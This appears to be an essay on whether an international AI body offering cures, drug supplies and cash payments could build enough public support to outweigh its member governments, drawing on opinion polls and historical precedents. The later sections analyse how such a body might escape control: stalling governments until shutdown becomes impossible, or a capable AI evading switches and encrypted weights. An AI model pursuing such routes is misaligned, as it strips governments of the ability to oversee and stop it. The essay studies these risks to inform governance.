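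That is a large rise, but few people will read 65 favourable examples in one sitting, and the poll did not test whether the effect lasted. It also measured trust in AI as a technology. Someone impressed by the cancer tool might trust AI or the Mayo Clinic more without wanting whoever built the AI to have power over governments.

### One cure, many treatments or a yearly payment?

A single cure would probably win intense but brief gratitude. Like the end of smallpox, it would remove the problem that made people need the organisation. A patient cured of hepatitis no longer needs the company that made the drug. A government could also expel the organisation and keep the cure. Once chemists know how to make a molecule, a government can license a local factory to copy it, as Brazil did with an HIV drug in 2007 after failing to agree a price with the manufacturer, Merck.

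A steady supply of new treatments would give patients something to lose if their government defied the AI body. In the earlier election example, a government that defied a popular vaccine organisation lost 35 votes in every 1,000 and gained 60. Suppose that 40 of those 1,000 voters take one of the AI body's drugs every day, and that each has two close relatives who vote. If half of these 120 people voted on the issue, the government would lose 60 votes from them and about 29 from milder supporters. It would still gain 60, so its net loss would be about 29 votes in every 1,000.

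However, those patients would need to know where their drugs came from. In Bangladesh, only about a quarter of people who had used the American-funded clinics knew who paid for them. If patients were equally unaware of the AI body's role, the government's losses would fall to about 49 votes, and it could safely defy the body again.

Patients would also need to believe that the dispute put their treatment at risk. If the drugs kept coming after a government ignored the body's rules on AI, patients would have little reason to vote on the issue. The body could make them care by threatening to stop deliveries, but a minister could then accuse foreigners of holding sick people hostage. Some voters would want the government to give in, while others would rally behind it. The threat would also destroy much of the goodwill the drugs had earned.

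The body could use new discoveries as a subtler form of leverage, by leaving a hostile country out of the next trials while still supplying it with existing drugs. Parents of children with untreatable illnesses would notice, and they might campaign hard. But the treatment would still be unproven, and most healthy voters would never hear of it.

A direct payment avoids many of these difficulties, because everyone receives it and it can carry the body's name. Alaska's oil dividend is a precedent, although voters there could not prevent cuts. Paying $1,000 a year to each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion, or around 7 per cent of the world economy. Forethought's much more modest plan would reserve a tenth of the project's shares for countries that kept to the rules. If the project made $1 trillion in profit a year and every government passed its share on to its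 citizens, each person would get about $12.

Governments can stop direct payments too. In July 2023, Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, started giving people cryptocurrency in return for eye scans. Thousands of Kenyans queued in Nairobi for tokens worth around $50. Kenya's government suspended the scheme within about ten days over privacy and security concerns. People wanted the money, but they had no loyalty to the project after a week or so, and the privacy concerns were serious. A payment that had arrived every year for a decade would be harder to stop. Even then, a government could tax it, block the transfers, or offer to match it.

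### Whom do people trust with AI?

An AI body would also have to persuade people that it should control the technology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on which kinds of AI regulation people prefer, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

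People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed to protect them from harm than if it aimed to promote innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally.

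People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. An international AI body would most need support in the United States and China, because they have the most advanced AI industries and are the most able to act independently.

The experiment did not cover medicine or a body that builds AI. "Technological innovation" is abstract, and people might give up more safety for a cancer drug than for innovation in general. More importantly, respondents could choose only between rules written by governments and rules written by firms. Those who chose international rules written by governments were supporting cooperation between states, which is very different from letting a secretariat overrule those states.

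Other polls suggest more support for international authority. In Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026), a survey of 22,029 people in 31 countries, nearly two thirds agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, up from a little over half in 2025. However, Global Nation campaigns for more cooperation, and the question gave environmental pollution as its example. People who want an international body to stop a neighbouring country from polluting a river may not want it to decide which AI they can use.

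People have only modest trust in familiar institutions to regulate AI. Across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. IT-Online reports from the same survey that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country.

These answers partly reflect what people already think of the institution. In Poland, 61 per cent of those who liked the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who did not. But an outside body can be trusted more than an unpopular government. Only 22 per cent of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, while about four in ten trusted the EU. An AI body might therefore have the most public support in countries where people distrust their national government, but those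 may not be the countries whose cooperation it most needs.

Technical ability does not by itself create trust. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority thought China had overtaken the United States in AI, but China was not the most trusted. People can be more worried about someone because they believe that person or group has the best technology.

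Americans have a particularly poor opinion of AI developers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. About 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

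An international body could benefit from this distrust if people saw it as an alternative to the companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. But a body that built AI would be part of the industry it was supposed to control. Under Forethought's plan, it would also hire one or more AI companies to build the AI, so people might associate it with the same executives they distrust.

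These findings suggest that the body might win more support by making AI safer than by making discoveries. Successful safety work is hard to see, though, and people can't credit the body for preventing a disaster they never knew was coming. Cures are visible, but they seem to matter less to people when they think about who should control AI.

### Rival suppliers, lost jobs and accidents

People would be less grateful to an international body if they could get similar help elsewhere. Many already get health advice from private companies' AI, and NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use has grown most among first-time users and people aged 45 or over. If a company's assistant detects a dangerous symptom and tells its user to see a doctor, the user has no reason to thank an international body. Governments in a dispute with the body could also turn to rival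 drug companies.

Forethought's plan would remove some of this competition, because members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. A monopoly would make the body harder to replace. But if a drug was too expensive or a promising trial failed, patients would know whom to blame, and critics could claim that competing companies would have done better.

Job losses could damage the organisation's popular support more than competition. The organisation that cured a woman's arthritis might also have built the AI that replaced her at work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found Americans optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about its effect on jobs, and pessimistic overall. Most people are healthy at any given time, while most adults under retirement age depend on a wage, their own or someone else's, so in an election more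 voters would probably be angry about jobs than grateful for medicine.

The best argument for combining cures with payments is that a generous income from the body would help make up for a worker's lost wages. The worker might come to depend on that income as much as a patient depends on a drug. But a national government could demand a share of the body's profits and pay its own citizens, and it would then get the credit.

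An accident could undo public support earned over years of good work. Lundgren and Tallberg compare attitudes to AI with attitudes to nuclear energy, which have changed sharply after dramatic events. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, the German government decided to close all the country's reactors, though nothing had gone wrong at any of them.

A closer example is the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, which the Philippines gave to more than 800,000 children from 2016. In November 2017, its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. Political hearings and alarming news coverage followed. Surveys by the anthropologist Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2018. A problem with one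 new product led people to lose confidence in vaccines that had protected children for decades.

An AI body could lose public support in several ways. A drug could have an unexpected side effect, the AI could fail in an unrelated use, or a private company's AI could cause a disaster that makes people afraid of AI in general. Patients whose lives depended on the body's drugs might stay loyal, but milder supporters, who make up most of any national majority, probably would not.

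### The case that the body could outweigh its members

The body would have the best chance of outweighing its members if it had several advantages at once. It would supply drugs that tens of millions of people needed every day, and no rival could match its next discoveries. It would pay each household enough to notice. Its AI would talk to patients, which persuades people better than written messages do, and could tell them who had developed their treatment.

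It would also earn its own money by selling services to companies and hospitals. Its work might continue if a few governments stopped paying, and it could afford to campaign in those countries' elections.

In that position, the body might only need to make each member reluctant to act against it first. For example, one founding government might want to close the project because its AI was becoming too powerful. If the other governments were unsure, their citizens were receiving cures and payments, and elections were approaching, they might ask for another study. The AI would improve in the meantime, and by the time the study was ready they might no longer be able to close the project. Each government would still have its formal right to refuse, but would have found it politically too difficult to use while it could still have stopped the project.

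Nothing in the experiments or the histories rules this out. French farmers, who had much less at stake than someone with a fatal illness, helped restrain a powerful president in 1965. Governments also find it hard to act against a distant danger when doing so means giving up an immediate benefit, and this body would be offering cures now while experts disagreed about the danger.

### The case that governments would stay in control

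The strongest objection is that the body's members would physically control its AI. Its data centres would stand on their territory and use their electricity. In Forethought's plan, half of the data centres would be in the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut them down. If technically possible, the project would also split and encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that a trained AI runs on, so that nobody could unlock them without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Popular approval might persuade a government not to use a switch, but it could not restart a data centre that had been shut down, so the body would still need governments' consent to run its AI.

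Forethought designed these controls mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also stop the project from escaping its members, as long as they worked. A very capable AI might get around them, but it would do so through its technical ability rather than public support.

Providing a useful service may not give an organisation the right to rule, even when people depend on it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses social media as the precedent. The platforms gave people new ways to speak and organise, and billions used them, yet the public still asked why a few companies should decide what others could say and see. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that hears appeals and gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company uses its power but not why it should have that power. Abiri proposes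 setting AI rules in institutions that people already accept as authoritative, explaining the rules in familiar terms and letting people challenge decisions. In most countries, those institutions belong to the state that an international AI body would be trying to outweigh.

Financial independence has not given international organisations power over their members either. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, earns more than nine tenths of its income from fees for services such as international patent applications, but governments still choose its leader and decide what its treaties contain. The comparison is loose, because an AI body would be far richer and more important to daily life. Still, it suggests that an organisation's own income protects it much better from budget cuts than from governments' legal control.

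On present evidence, the case for continued government control is stronger, at least until AI becomes capable enough to overcome physical and legal limits. Nobody can confidently estimate how governments would behave if the body gained all its advantages within a year or two, leaving officials little time to understand what was happening.

An international AI body that cured diseases would be new in several ways. No international organisation has been the main source of new treatments for the whole world, or held a private conversation with each person it helped. None has grown more capable from month to month while its members debated what to do about it. Every international organisation so far has also needed large numbers of people to do its work, which lets governments put pressure on it through visas, salaries and appointments. An AI body could do most of its work without people, so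 its laboratories might keep running even if a government called its citizens home. Whether the work continued might then depend on who controlled the electricity supply.
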